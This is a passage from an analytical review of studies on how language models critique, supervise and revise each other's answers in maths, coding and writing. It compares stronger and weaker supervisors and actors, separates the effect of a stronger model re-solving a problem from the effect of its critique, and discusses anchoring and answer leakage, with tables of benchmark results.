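Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b each supervised gpt-oss-20b on all three tests, so its two supervised scores can be compared without using its doubtful solo score. By Chen's figures, Gemma 4 is the stronger supervisor on every test, by 10.9 points on AIME, 4.2 on GPQA and 20 on LiveCodeBench, although errors in the solo scores make those gaps uncertain.

On AIME, the actor's best score was 70.0% under Gemma 4 and 63.3% under gpt-oss-120b, a difference of two problems. On GPQA, its best scores were 73.2% and 72.2%, a difference of two questions, but after the fourth round the actor scored 4.5 points lower under Gemma 4. On LiveCodeBench, the actor did better under the supervisor with the lower listed score, 41.2% to 36.3%. These results come from single runs, and differences this small could easily reverse if the runs were repeated. Chen promised averages over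 several runs in a later version.

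## Experiments that change one model and keep the other fixed

Comparing two supervisors of the same actor avoids one problem with correlations across model pairs. Both gains are measured from the actor's solo score, so the difference between them is the difference between the two supervised scores. Giving two actors the same draft and critique has a similar advantage, because both start from the same score.

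### Stronger feedback on programs

An early experiment of this kind used programming. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, split program repair into three steps so that they could replace the supervisor without changing the actor:

1. The actor writes a program, which then runs against a set of tests.
2. If the program fails, the supervisor reads the problem, the program and the error message, and explains in words what went wrong.
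3. The actor uses the explanation to write a repaired program.

The tests determine which programs need repair, so the supervisor has to explain errors but not detect them. Correct programs never reach the supervisor, so the break rate is zero and any gain depends only on the fix rate.

Olausson and colleagues compared each set-up with having the actor write the same number of programs from scratch. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of Python exercises ranging from introductory to competition level, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 mostly did no better by explaining and repairing their own programs than by starting afresh. When a stronger supervisor wrote the explanations (GPT-3.5 for Code Llama, and GPT-4 for GPT-3.5), both actors did better than with fresh attempts or self-repair at every budget. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Code Llama also gained more from GPT-4's feedback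 than from GPT-3.5's.

These budgets count programs but not explanations. Counting all the generated text gave the same overall trends, but GPT-4's text cost more than GPT-3.5's. The experiment also doesn't compare GPT-4 explaining errors with GPT-4 writing the programs itself.

Olausson and colleagues used people as the better supervisor for GPT-4, the strongest actor. Sixteen participants commented on 40 of GPT-4's failing programs, with two people commenting on each. For each program, GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each of the two human comments and 25 from each of two explanations of its own.

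| Problem level | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's own feedback | Repairs that passed, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Human feedback helped most, in relative terms, on the hardest problems, most likely because it was more accurate. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's were clearly wrong, compared with 7 of the human ones. People also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did, and they suggested large changes to the program slightly more often. Only two human comments contained code or pseudocode, so the participants were not simply supplying finished programs.

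### Newer models need less explanation

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, repeated the self-repair part of this work with seven newer models. Each model worked without a supervisor, saw only the raw error message from its failed program, and had up to five attempts. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. Arimbur presents this as an update to the 2023 finding that weaker models get little from self-repair.

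The update is smaller than it seems because the two studies use different baselines. Arimbur counts a problem as solved once any attempt passes, so the score can't fall with more attempts, and a model would score higher with five attempts than with one even if it never saw an error message. Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh attempts for four of the models. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with fresh attempts (79.9% against 76.8%), much as weak models did in 2023. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout did better with repair, by 2.4 and 3.6 points, and Qwen3 32B tied. The fresh attempts used a more random sampling setting, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of repair either.

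Arimbur's data also show that two actors can gain the same number of points while fixing very different shares of their failures. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each repaired 16 HumanEval programs, a gain of 9.8 points. But Llama started with 54 failures and Gemini with only 22, so their fix rates were 30% and 73%. Gemini's failures were presumably on harder problems, too.

An explanation from a stronger model probably helps most when the error message is uninformative. Models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, which the error message identifies, but only about 45% of programs that ran but gave a wrong result.

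### Changing each role in turn

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues published an experiment that changed the supervisor and the actor separately. Their actors revised responses to 1,000 requests from WritingBench, a test of writing tasks such as stories, reports and poems. They measured three things, all on a ten-point scale:

- **Critique quality** is a rating by gpt-oss-120b, which read the draft and the critique but not the revision.
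- **Adherence** is a second rating by the same model of how fully the revision carried out the critique.
- **Gain** is the benchmark's quality score for the revision minus its score for the draft.

The table shows how much each measure changed when a larger model replaced a smaller one. In the last four rows, the smaller actor wrote the draft and the critique stayed the same.

| Role changed | Actor | Supervisor | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
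|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B → 32B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Supervisor | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B → 32B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Supervisor | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B → 32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Supervisor | Llama 3B | Llama 8B → 70B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Supervisor | Llama 8B | Llama 8B → 70B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
| Actor | Qwen3 4B → 32B | Qwen3 32B | same | +1.296 | +0.375 |
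| Actor | Qwen3 8B → 32B | Qwen3 32B | same | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Actor | Llama 3B → 70B | Llama 70B | same | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Actor | Llama 8B → 70B | Llama 70B | same | +1.094 | +0.322 |

Larger supervisors wrote better-rated critiques every time, but the average gain rose by only 0.09. Larger actors followed the same critiques much more closely and raised the average gain by 0.39.

Some of the actor upgrades were also bigger jumps in size, so the fairest comparison starts with an 8B model in both roles and upgrades one role at a time. With Qwen3, moving the supervisor to 32B added 0.094, and then moving the actor to 32B added 0.314. With Llama, the same steps to 70B added 0.146 and 0.322. Upgrading the actor added 2.2 to 3.3 times as much as upgrading the supervisor.

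Even that ratio may overstate the actor's ability to use criticism, because a 70B model would probably improve a 3B model's story without any critique, and this part of the experiment had no control for that. The rise in adherence is evidence that larger actors followed the critique more closely, but it doesn't show how much this contributed to the gain.

The supervisor's effect is also less trivial than it looks. It was positive in all five comparisons, and 0.09 on this scale equals 0.9 points on the 100-point scale that Kim and colleagues use for their other results. On that scale, the entire gain from an untrained gpt-oss-120b supervisor was only 1.5 points.

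#### How much the words of the critique add

A second experiment did include controls. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts, which averaged 72.33 out of 100, with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| A generic critique, the same for every draft | +1.01 |
| A trained 8B supervisor's critique of some other draft | +0.55 |
| An untrained gpt-oss-120b's critique of this draft | +1.49 |
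| The trained 8B supervisor's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

Revising a second time without comments produced about a third of the largest gain. The remaining 1.8 points required a critique of the draft being revised, because the same supervisor's comments on another text helped less than no comments.

The controls matter most for gpt-oss-120b. Its critiques appear to add 1.49 points, but only about 0.5 points of that is beyond what the actor achieved without a critique. Many critique experiments report only the apparent gain.

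#### When a critique asks too much

Kim and colleagues suggest that some critiques from larger models fail because the actor can't carry them out. Their main example is a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the characters, conflict and themes.

The 8B supervisor requested fairly self-contained changes, such as adding a former rival, linking calligraphy to freedom, and showing at the end how the hero's journey had affected others. The Qwen3-8B actor made most of these changes, adding the rival, expanding the mentor's part, and having villagers adopt the hero's calligraphy as a symbol of peace.

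The 32B supervisor's critique was to redesign the story so that the symbolism, the villain's motives, the rival's storyline, the climax, the ending and the dialogue all worked together. The same actor adopted a few symbols and improved one exchange of dialogue, but it did not connect the rival to the climax, and the dialogue remained preachy. The judge rated the larger model's critique higher than the smaller model's (9.00 against 8.33), but the actor's adherence fell from 8.75 to 3.50.

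Kim and colleagues call this a reachability gap. They found the same pattern in a report on quantum computing, a comparison of two sets of earbuds, and a love poem. For the poem, the larger model recommended 12 to 14 lines and a progression through the seasons, but the actor wrote 17 lines without the progression.

The four cases are illustrations, chosen because the critique's rating rose while adherence fell. Across all 1,000 requests, this actor's adherence fell by only 0.22 with the larger supervisor, and its gain rose slightly, as did the 4B actor's. An actor that ignores half of an ambitious critique can still produce a better text than if it had followed all of a modest one. Low adherence therefore means that some advice went unused, but not necessarily that the text is worse.

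#### Training a supervisor for one actor

The trained supervisor in the control experiment learned from how its actor revised drafts in response to its critiques. For each draft, the supervisor wrote four critiques, and the actor revised the draft once using each critique. A judge, again gpt-oss-120b, read the request, draft, critique and revision and gave a score from 1 to 10, which Kim and colleagues call TAISCORE. Training made the supervisor more likely to write critiques that scored above the average of their group of four and less likely to write those that scored below it. Because the same actor revised the same draft all four times, any difference in the scores had to come from the critiques or from chance.

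Training with TAISCORE as the reward led to a gain of 2.78 points. Two simpler rewards led to smaller gains. Rewarding only critiques that looked good led to 1.90 points, and rewarding only better revisions led to 2.11.

The trained 8B supervisor also produced nearly twice the gain that the untrained gpt-oss-120b did, although it is a fifteenth of the size. But gpt-oss-120b graded all the critiques in training, so the small model had learned from the large one's judgement, and the result isn't good evidence that a supervisor's ability is unimportant. It does suggest that strong models don't automatically write the critiques that help a particular actor most, and that training can close much of the gap.

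Kim and colleagues then trained the actor as well, teaching it to prefer its successful revisions to its original drafts. The aim was to improve its first drafts, so the actor was scored on answers written without a critique. Its WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 75.41 after training on revisions guided by gpt-oss-120b's critiques, and to 75.96 when the critiques came from the trained supervisor. Alternating between training the supervisor and training the actor for three rounds raised the score to 76.72. On a test of research reports, the share of expected key points that the actor covered rose from 71.9% to 73.5% with gpt-oss-120b's critiques, 75.2% with the trained supervisor's, and 76.1% with alternating training.

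Human readers agreed with the model-scored writing test, where differences of half a point could easily be an artefact of the scoring. Three students compared responses to 50 requests from the actor trained with the small supervisor and the actor trained with gpt-oss-120b, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the first actor on 35 requests and the second on 7. As a check on the training judge, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions and agreed with it on 78% of the pairs that neither model scored as a tie.

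Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a critique must suit its actor. They trained three copies of the 8B supervisor, each with a different actor, then used all three to train Qwen3-8B.

| Supervisor used to train Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| 8B, trained with Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 |
| 8B, trained with Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 75.41 |
| 8B, trained with Qwen3-8B itself | 75.96 |

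The small supervisor beat the large one only when it had trained with the actor it was going to help. That fits the idea of matching, but another possible explanation is that training with a weak actor makes a supervisor worse for every actor, since good critiques go unrewarded when the actor can't act on them. Ruling this out would require testing whether the supervisor trained with the 3B model helps that model more than the other two supervisors do.

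### Guides and supervisors trained on the actor's results

*EXECTUNE* (Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to advice given before the answer. A small guide model reads the problem and writes a strategy, and a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain then writes the solution. Like a supervisor's criticism of a draft, the guide's advice is useful only if the commercial model can carry it out.

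Lingam and colleagues call this property executability. Let q(s, z) be the probability that the actor succeeds on problem s when it has strategy z. The guide's executability on that problem is the average of q over the strategies the guide might write:

α(s) = E[q(s, z)]

They also prove a limit on how far the guided actor can fall behind a strong reference model. For tasks with a single answer that is either right or wrong, the limit works out as

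reference accuracy − guided accuracy ≤ 2 × (1 − average α)

If average executability is 0.9, the shortfall is at most 20 points. At 0.5 or below, the limit is 100 points or more, which rules nothing out. The proof also assumes that the actor behaves exactly like the reference model whenever it carries out a strategy successfully. The theorem therefore mostly formalizes the sensible goal of training the guide on the actor's success rather than on how good the advice looks.

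The training has two stages. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes strategies and the actor tries them. Only strategies that lead the actor to a correct solution become training examples for the guide, and Sonnet revises the ones that fail. In the second stage, the guide is trained with reinforcement learning. It earns reward when the actor succeeds and loses some when the actor does worse than it would have without help. A judge adds a bonus for good strategies, but withholds it if the strategy gives away the final answer.

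The guide was Qwen3-1.7B. The actor was Claude 3.5 Haiku for GSM8K and the older Claude 3 Haiku for the two programming tests, HumanEval and KodCode.

| | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 70.9% | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| Guide alone, before training | 73.4% | 47.5% | 71.4% |
| Actor with untrained guide | 73.5% | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Actor with guide after the first stage | 81.1% | 76.7% | 84.2% |
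| Actor with guide after both stages | 93.6% | 84.0% | 91.5% |

The GSM8K result is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The guide was already slightly better than the actor at these problems, and it then trained on more of them, so it may have learned to solve them and pass most of the working on to the actor. The rule against giving away answers only partly prevents this, because in the basic version of the reward, a guide that reveals the answer loses its bonus but keeps the reward for the actor's success.

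KodCode is better evidence because the guide could solve fewer than half of its problems before training, yet it raised the actor's score by 15 points. All the guided results use the same actor and the same base model for the guide, so the improvement from 72.6% to 84.0% comes from training the guide.

Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, return to the standard loop of draft, critique and revision, but train both models. Their method, Bi-NAC, treats this as one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the actor learns to make the best use of the supervisor's critiques. In the outer one, the supervisor learns to write the critiques that lead to the most correct answers once the actor has adapted:

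maximise U(φ, θ\*(φ)) over φ

Here φ is the supervisor, θ\*(φ) is the actor adapted to it, and U is the expected accuracy of the revised answers. Fully retraining the actor after each small change to the supervisor would take too long, so Bi-NAC updates the two together and adds a term to the objective that approximates the nested problem.

Singh and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered, using Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. The accuracy of the first answers is the final accuracy minus the improvement between drafts and revisions.

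| What they trained | First answer | Improvement on revision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 25.8% | +9.6 | 35.4% |
| Supervisor only | 29.2% | +8.8 | 38.0% |
| Actor only, with a fixed generic comment as feedback | 32.2% | +7.4 | 39.6% |
| Both, without the nested objective | 32.2% | +9.6 | 41.8% |
| Both, with the nested objective | 35.2% | +11.4 | 46.6% |

The full method beat two untrained models by 11.2 points. But 9.4 of those points came from better first answers, which the actor wrote before seeing any critique, and only 1.8 came from more successful revision.

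The actor in the second row is the same untrained model as in the first, so its first answers should be equally accurate, but they differ by 3.4 points. Training the supervisor appears to have raised final accuracy by 2.6 points, but this is less than the difference in first answers, and revision with the trained supervisor improved accuracy less. A judge rated the trained supervisor's feedback higher, at 3.0 out of 5 compared with 2.1, but as with the larger supervisors on WritingBench, better-rated feedback did not clearly improve the actor's revisions.

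Singh and colleagues also tested all four actor-supervisor pairings of a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size. Across tests of maths, code and science, using Qwen instead of Llama as the actor raised final accuracy by 1.7 to 3.5 points. Using Qwen instead of Llama as the supervisor raised it by 0.6 to 2.2 points, with most of the benefit going to the weaker actor. The direction is the same as in the writing experiment, but a better actor would get a higher final score even if it ignored the critique. The differences are also about the same size as the inconsistencies in the paper's data, where the all-Llama pair scores 44.6% on MATH-500 in this comparison and 46.6% elsewhere.

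### The same help for actors of different strength

Two other experiments tested how the benefit of a supervisor varies with the actor. *Keep the Image in Mind* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering geometry questions about diagrams. The actor looks at the image and keeps separate written lists of what it sees and what it infers. The supervisor never sees the image, but it checks the lists for contradictions and can ask the actor to look again. Zhu and colleagues ran the system on 500 questions with and without the supervisor.

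| Actor | Without supervisor | With supervisor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.8% | 48.8% | +12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 50.8% | 58.75% | +7.95 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69.8% | 68.5% | −1.3 |

The break-even arithmetic is enough to explain the pattern, though Zhu and colleagues may also be right to conclude that strong actors need a supervisor less because they contradict themselves less often. If supervision fixed 27% of wrong answers and broke 13.5% of right ones for every actor, the gains would be about +12, +6 and −1 points. I chose those two rates to match the first and last rows, and the middle result is within two points of the actual gain.

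Zhu and colleagues also varied the supervisor, matching its size to the actor's. With Qwen3.8-Flash, removing the supervisor also removed a final check of the answer against the image. Without the supervisor, that system answered about seven fewer questions correctly, though it used 60% less text.

*A2utoLPBench* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) kept one supervisor, MiMo-V2.5, fixed across five actors on 53 difficult linear programming problems. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that provides enough protein. The actor, with its extended reasoning switched off, turns a word problem into a program that computes the answer. The supervisor reads the program and its output, then agrees or gives a reason for disagreeing, for up to three rounds.

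| Actor | Solved alone | Solved with MiMo-V2.5 as supervisor | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8 | 16 | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 17 | +6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 11 | 15 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 14 | 16 | +2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |

MiMo-V2.5 solved only 7 of the problems on its own, fewer than any of the actors. Headroom was therefore negative for every actor, but four of the five improved.

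Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 make the most useful comparison because they had the same solo score, the same supervisor and the same room to improve. With the supervisor, Kimi-K2.5 doubled its score, while GPT-5.4 solved one fewer problem than it had alone. The supervisor objected to GPT-5.4's work on 14 problems, and GPT-5.4 got the right answer on only two of them. On the rest, it repeated its mistake or wrote a program that produced no output. In one diet problem, the supervisor objected that the plan relied entirely on rice, and GPT-5.4 responded by changing the amount of rice. Ren and colleagues conclude that an actor needs a certain level of ability to act on a critique. GPT-5.4 might well have reached that level with its reasoning switched on.

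In the supervised runs, the actor's instructions also included a short guide to common mistakes in linear programming, with a worked example, so some of the gains may come from the guide rather than the critiques. Ren and colleagues did not test the guide separately, and they trace one of GPT-5.4's failures to it.

Another comparison kept the actor fixed and changed the supervisor. With DeepSeek-V4 as the actor, DeepSeek-V4 and the weaker MiMo-V2.5 each corrected four wrong answers as supervisor, but MiMo-V2.5 also turned two right answers wrong, while DeepSeek-V4 turned none. On an easier set, where MiMo-V2.5 solved 52 of 53 problems alone, its score fell to 48 under its own supervision and rose to 53 under DeepSeek-V4's. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a better supervisor can help a strong actor mainly by flagging fewer right answers as wrong.

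### Why writing may differ from mathematics

The correlation between headroom and gain could reflect supervisors that write better critiques or actors that have more errors to fix. Changing one model at a time separates these explanations. In these experiments, better supervisors usually helped, but actors also differed in how well they used the same help, which headroom does not measure and the actors' solo scores did not always predict.

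How much each factor matters probably depends on the task. On WritingBench, the larger supervisors' critiques were only 0.1 to 0.3 points better on a ten-point scale, so it is not surprising that they added little. Most capable models can find something reasonable to say about a story. The choice of supervisor should matter more in mathematics and programming, where a weaker supervisor may be wrong about where the error is. GPT-4 was wrong about this in 40% of its explanations of its own failed programs.

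Critiques in mathematics can also be easier to act on. An actor that learns it copied 20 as 16 needs little skill to correct the number and continue, but one that learns a story's rival should play a part in the climax still has to write the new climax. The actor's ability would therefore limit improvement more in writing than in mathematics, although the linear-programming results show that some technical corrections also require a complete redesign.

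The scoring also differs. A revision can make a story slightly better or worse, whereas a maths answer is usually either right or wrong, both before and after revision. WritingBench's average quality scores therefore have no direct equivalent of the break rate.

None of these studies ran the full two-way experiment on mathematics. That experiment would give several actors the same drafts and critiques, vary the supervisor separately, and report fix and break rates alongside a control in which each actor revises without a critique. Singh and colleagues came closest with their four pairings, but they retrained both models for each pairing, so neither model was held fixed.

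## Whether the critique or the stronger model's own solution produces the gain

A stronger model can raise the score by re-solving the problem or by putting its own solution in the critique, so comparing scores before and after supervision can't show whether the criticism itself helped.

In most experiments on this question, the reviewer writes the final answer and the actor never revises, so the experiments test re-solving and provide only indirect evidence about critique.

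### Splitting the gain into three parts

In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, published in April 2026, Ning, Li and Yu compared four conditions:

1. The weaker model answers the question alone.
2. The stronger model reviews that answer and writes the final one.
3. The stronger model answers alone, with the same prompt that the weaker model had.
4. The stronger model gets the review prompt with an empty draft, which looks like an answer but contains nothing about the question.

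For multiple-choice questions, the empty draft was two generic sentences and an arbitrary answer letter. For programming problems, it was a valid program that does nothing.

The total gain is the score in condition 2 minus the score in condition 1. It splits into three effects:

- **Re-solving** is the stronger model's score alone minus the weaker model's score alone.
- **Scaffold** is the stronger model's score with an empty draft minus its score alone.
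- **Content** is the stronger model's score with the real draft minus its score with an empty one.

The intermediate scores cancel, so the three effects always add up to the total gain.

On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o-mini alone answered 66 of 198 questions correctly (33.3%). When Gemini 3 Flash reviewed its answers, the total rose to 173 (87.4%). But Gemini alone got 178 right (89.9%), and with an empty draft it got 179 (90.4%). Re-solving therefore added 112 correct answers (56.6 percentage points) and the scaffold added 1 (0.5 points), while the content of the draft subtracted 6 (3.0 points), for a net gain of 107.

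The results for individual questions also support this. Gemini's review fixed 110 of GPT-4o-mini's 132 wrong answers, and Gemini also solved 105 of those 110 questions without seeing a draft.

The split shows that the draft added nothing to the final score, but not how Gemini used the draft. Gemini may have read GPT-4o-mini's reasoning closely and found the flaw, but the fix still counts as re-solving if Gemini would have been right without the draft.

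### Weak drafts on three tests

Ning, Li and Yu ran the same comparison with a second pair of models and on two more tests, 451 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 1,054 problems from LiveCodeBench. In the table, pair A is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reviewed by GPT-5-mini, and pair B is GPT-4o-mini reviewed by Gemini 3 Flash. Scores are percentages and effects are percentage points.

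| Test | Pair | Weak alone | Strong reviews draft | Strong alone | Strong with empty draft | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | A | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA | B | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | A | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | B | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
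| LiveCodeBench | A | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | B | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On the two multiple-choice tests, re-solving accounts for most of the gain, and none of the content effects is statistically significant. Pair A did slightly better with review than GPT-5-mini did alone, while pair B did slightly worse with review than Gemini did alone. The largest of these differences, 19 questions on Humanity's Last Exam in favour of Gemini alone, falls just short of significance.

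Weak drafts did measurable harm only on LiveCodeBench, where both reviewers solved more problems after seeing an empty program than after seeing the weaker model's attempt. For pair A, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. Ning, Li and Yu suggest that the reviewer keeps too much of the draft, such as fragile code for reading the input, when it could write something sounder from scratch.

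#### Why an empty program helped so much

On LiveCodeBench, the scaffold effect is far larger than any content effect. A stub, a program that does nothing, raised Gemini's score from 43.1% to 86.0%. Ning, Li and Yu argue that a stub changes the task from an open-ended one to completing a program, so the model handles input, output and structure more carefully. They ruled out one simpler explanation, that the stub helped by revealing the required function name, because a stub without the name worked almost as well.

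However, the experiment added the stub and the review instructions together, so either could be responsible. Gemini's low score when working alone understates its ability, because the same model solved twice as many problems when given no new information about them. Many of the failures may have been errors in format rather than reasoning.

One result with the roles reversed supports this. GPT-4o-mini solved only 28.2% of the problems alone, yet when it reviewed Gemini's programs, the share that passed rose from 43.7% to 51.6%. A model that weak at programming is unlikely to have corrected many of Gemini's algorithms, but it could have fixed how the programs handled input and output.

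On this test, the comparison that matters to a developer is between review and the empty stub, since the stub doesn't require a weaker model. Review of the weak drafts scored 3.1 and 7.9 points lower than the stub.

The counterpart to re-solving in writing, where there is no single right answer, is rewriting the draft in the reviser's own style. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and it moved the text towards the reviser's own way of writing more than it corrected the draft's errors.

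### Strong drafts and weak reviewers

Ning, Li and Yu also swapped the roles, so the stronger model wrote the draft and the weaker one wrote the final answer. This is closer to supervising a weak actor, because the weak model has to use the strong model's work.

| Test | Pair | Strong model's draft | Weak model alone | Weak model after reading the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | A | 77.3% | 62.6% | 72.2% |
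| GPQA | B | 89.9% | 34.3% | 57.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | A | 18.0% | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | B | 41.7% | 11.1% | 22.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | A | 59.5% | 52.2% | 64.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | B | 43.7% | 28.2% | 51.6% |

Every weak model scored higher with the strong model's draft than alone. The content effect was significant in every row except pair A on Humanity's Last Exam, where the strong model's drafts were right only 18% of the time.

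The content effects slightly overstate the benefit on multiple-choice questions. The empty draft contained an arbitrary letter, which was usually wrong, and all four weak-reviewer scores on these tests were a little lower with it than with no draft. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini's content effect is 26.8 points, but it scored 23.2 points higher than it did alone.

That gain closed 42% of the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. GPT-4o-mini was shown Gemini's right answer on 178 of the 198 questions but got only 114 right, so it must have rejected or introduced errors into at least 64 of Gemini's right answers.

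A complete solution also gives more help than a critique is supposed to, since it contains the answer. GPT-4o-mini had no draft of its own to revise, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model could use comments on its mistakes.

### Two coding models review each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions of review with two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, then reviewed its own programs and the other model's. The reviewer could read the problem and the draft but couldn't run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a new version, so here too the reviewer wrote the final answer.

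Xiang and colleagues counted how many failing programs each reviewer fixed and how many working ones it broke, which gives the fix and break rates.

| Writer | Reviewer | Before review | After review | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |
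| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, but Claude alone would have solved 106 problems instead of 104, at about half the cost per problem. The experiment did not test Claude with an empty draft, so it can't show how much Claude relied on GPT-5.5's programs.

Most of the improvement didn't need a stronger reviewer. GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own programs, and using Claude as the reviewer instead solved only six more problems. Some fixes also required little skill. In one case that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the scoring software from reading the program. They didn't count how many fixes were like this.

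GPT-5.5 reduced Claude's score by 8.6 points, and Claude's high starting accuracy explains only a little of that loss. Claude would have lost about one point if GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken Claude's programs at the same rates as its own. The actual loss was larger because GPT-5.5 fixed a smaller share of Claude's failures and broke a larger share of Claude's working programs. The ten problems that Claude failed were probably harder than most of the 33 that GPT-5.5 failed, and the fix rate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten problems.

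In one inspected case, GPT-5.5 introduced an error when it replaced the sorted list in Claude's correct solution with a different data structure. Xiang and colleagues have the impression that GPT-5.5 tended to rewrite programs when unsure, while Claude made smaller repairs, but they didn't measure this. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a change is needed before it writes any code.

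### When a draft misleads a stronger reviewer

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, found that a strong reviewer usually does worse with a weak draft than without one. If re-solving were the whole explanation, it would do equally well either way. They tested 48 pairs of open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning.

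Review by the stronger model raised the weaker model's score in 42 of the 48 pairs, and the average gain across all 48 was 7.6 points. The reviewed answers scored higher than the stronger model alone in only one pair, and on average they scored 3.1 points lower. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's review raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 33.2 points, to about 74%, but Qwen3-8B alone scored 80.6%.

The cause was anchoring, in which the reviewer follows the draft even though it could have found the right answer alone. One problem was to count the whole numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama listed the primes only as far as 29 and answered 10. Working alone, Qwen answered 11. When it reviewed Llama's solution, it wrote down the correct upper limit of 31 but repeated the list that stopped at 29 and answered 10.

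Across all the pairs, Zhang and Shrestha looked at questions that the stronger model solved alone and the weaker one did not. After reading the weaker model's answer, the stronger model got only 40% of these right. Models that reviewed their own right answers kept nearly all of them in mathematics and 91% in general knowledge, so having to answer again does not explain the drop.

Longer reasoning reduced the anchoring but didn't remove the loss. On problems that Qwen had solved alone and Llama had missed, Qwen with extended reasoning still gave the right answer 93% of the time when reviewing Llama's work, up from 77%, and it seldom adopted Llama's wrong answer. It still scored 2.8 points lower overall when reviewing than when working alone. Some of that loss may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once doesn't always solve it again.

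These results also cast doubt on whether a draft generally helps in programming. Zhang and Shrestha gave the same instructions about the final program's format for both tasks, and stronger reviewers scored 3.5 points lower when reviewing than when working alone. Their programming test differed from the one Ning, Li and Yu used, but the result fits the suspicion that the large scaffold effect on LiveCodeBench came from format.

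### Answer leakage in the standard loop

Researchers call it answer leakage when a critique gives the weaker model the solution. The improvement is real, but it isn't evidence that the weaker model understood its mistake.

Some definitions of leakage are stricter than others. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) counts any explicit statement of the correct answer as leakage. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, also counts equivalent forms and key intermediate results that the student was supposed to derive. A tutor that writes "20 + 4" for the question 2 × 12 has leaked the answer under the second definition, but not clearly under the first.

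#### Masking and auditing

The most direct control is to hide the answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the supervisor sees the correct answer and must explain the actor's errors without revealing it. Software then masks the answer wherever it appears in the critique, including every way of writing the correct letter on multiple-choice questions. *In-Place Feedback* uses a similar procedure.

Masking removes the answer but can leave enough to reconstruct it. In the AIME example from Chen, masking the final number would leave the instruction to subtract 1. A stricter filter would also have to remove intermediate results, but those are often the useful part of a critique, and past a certain point explaining an error can't be clearly separated from solving the problem.

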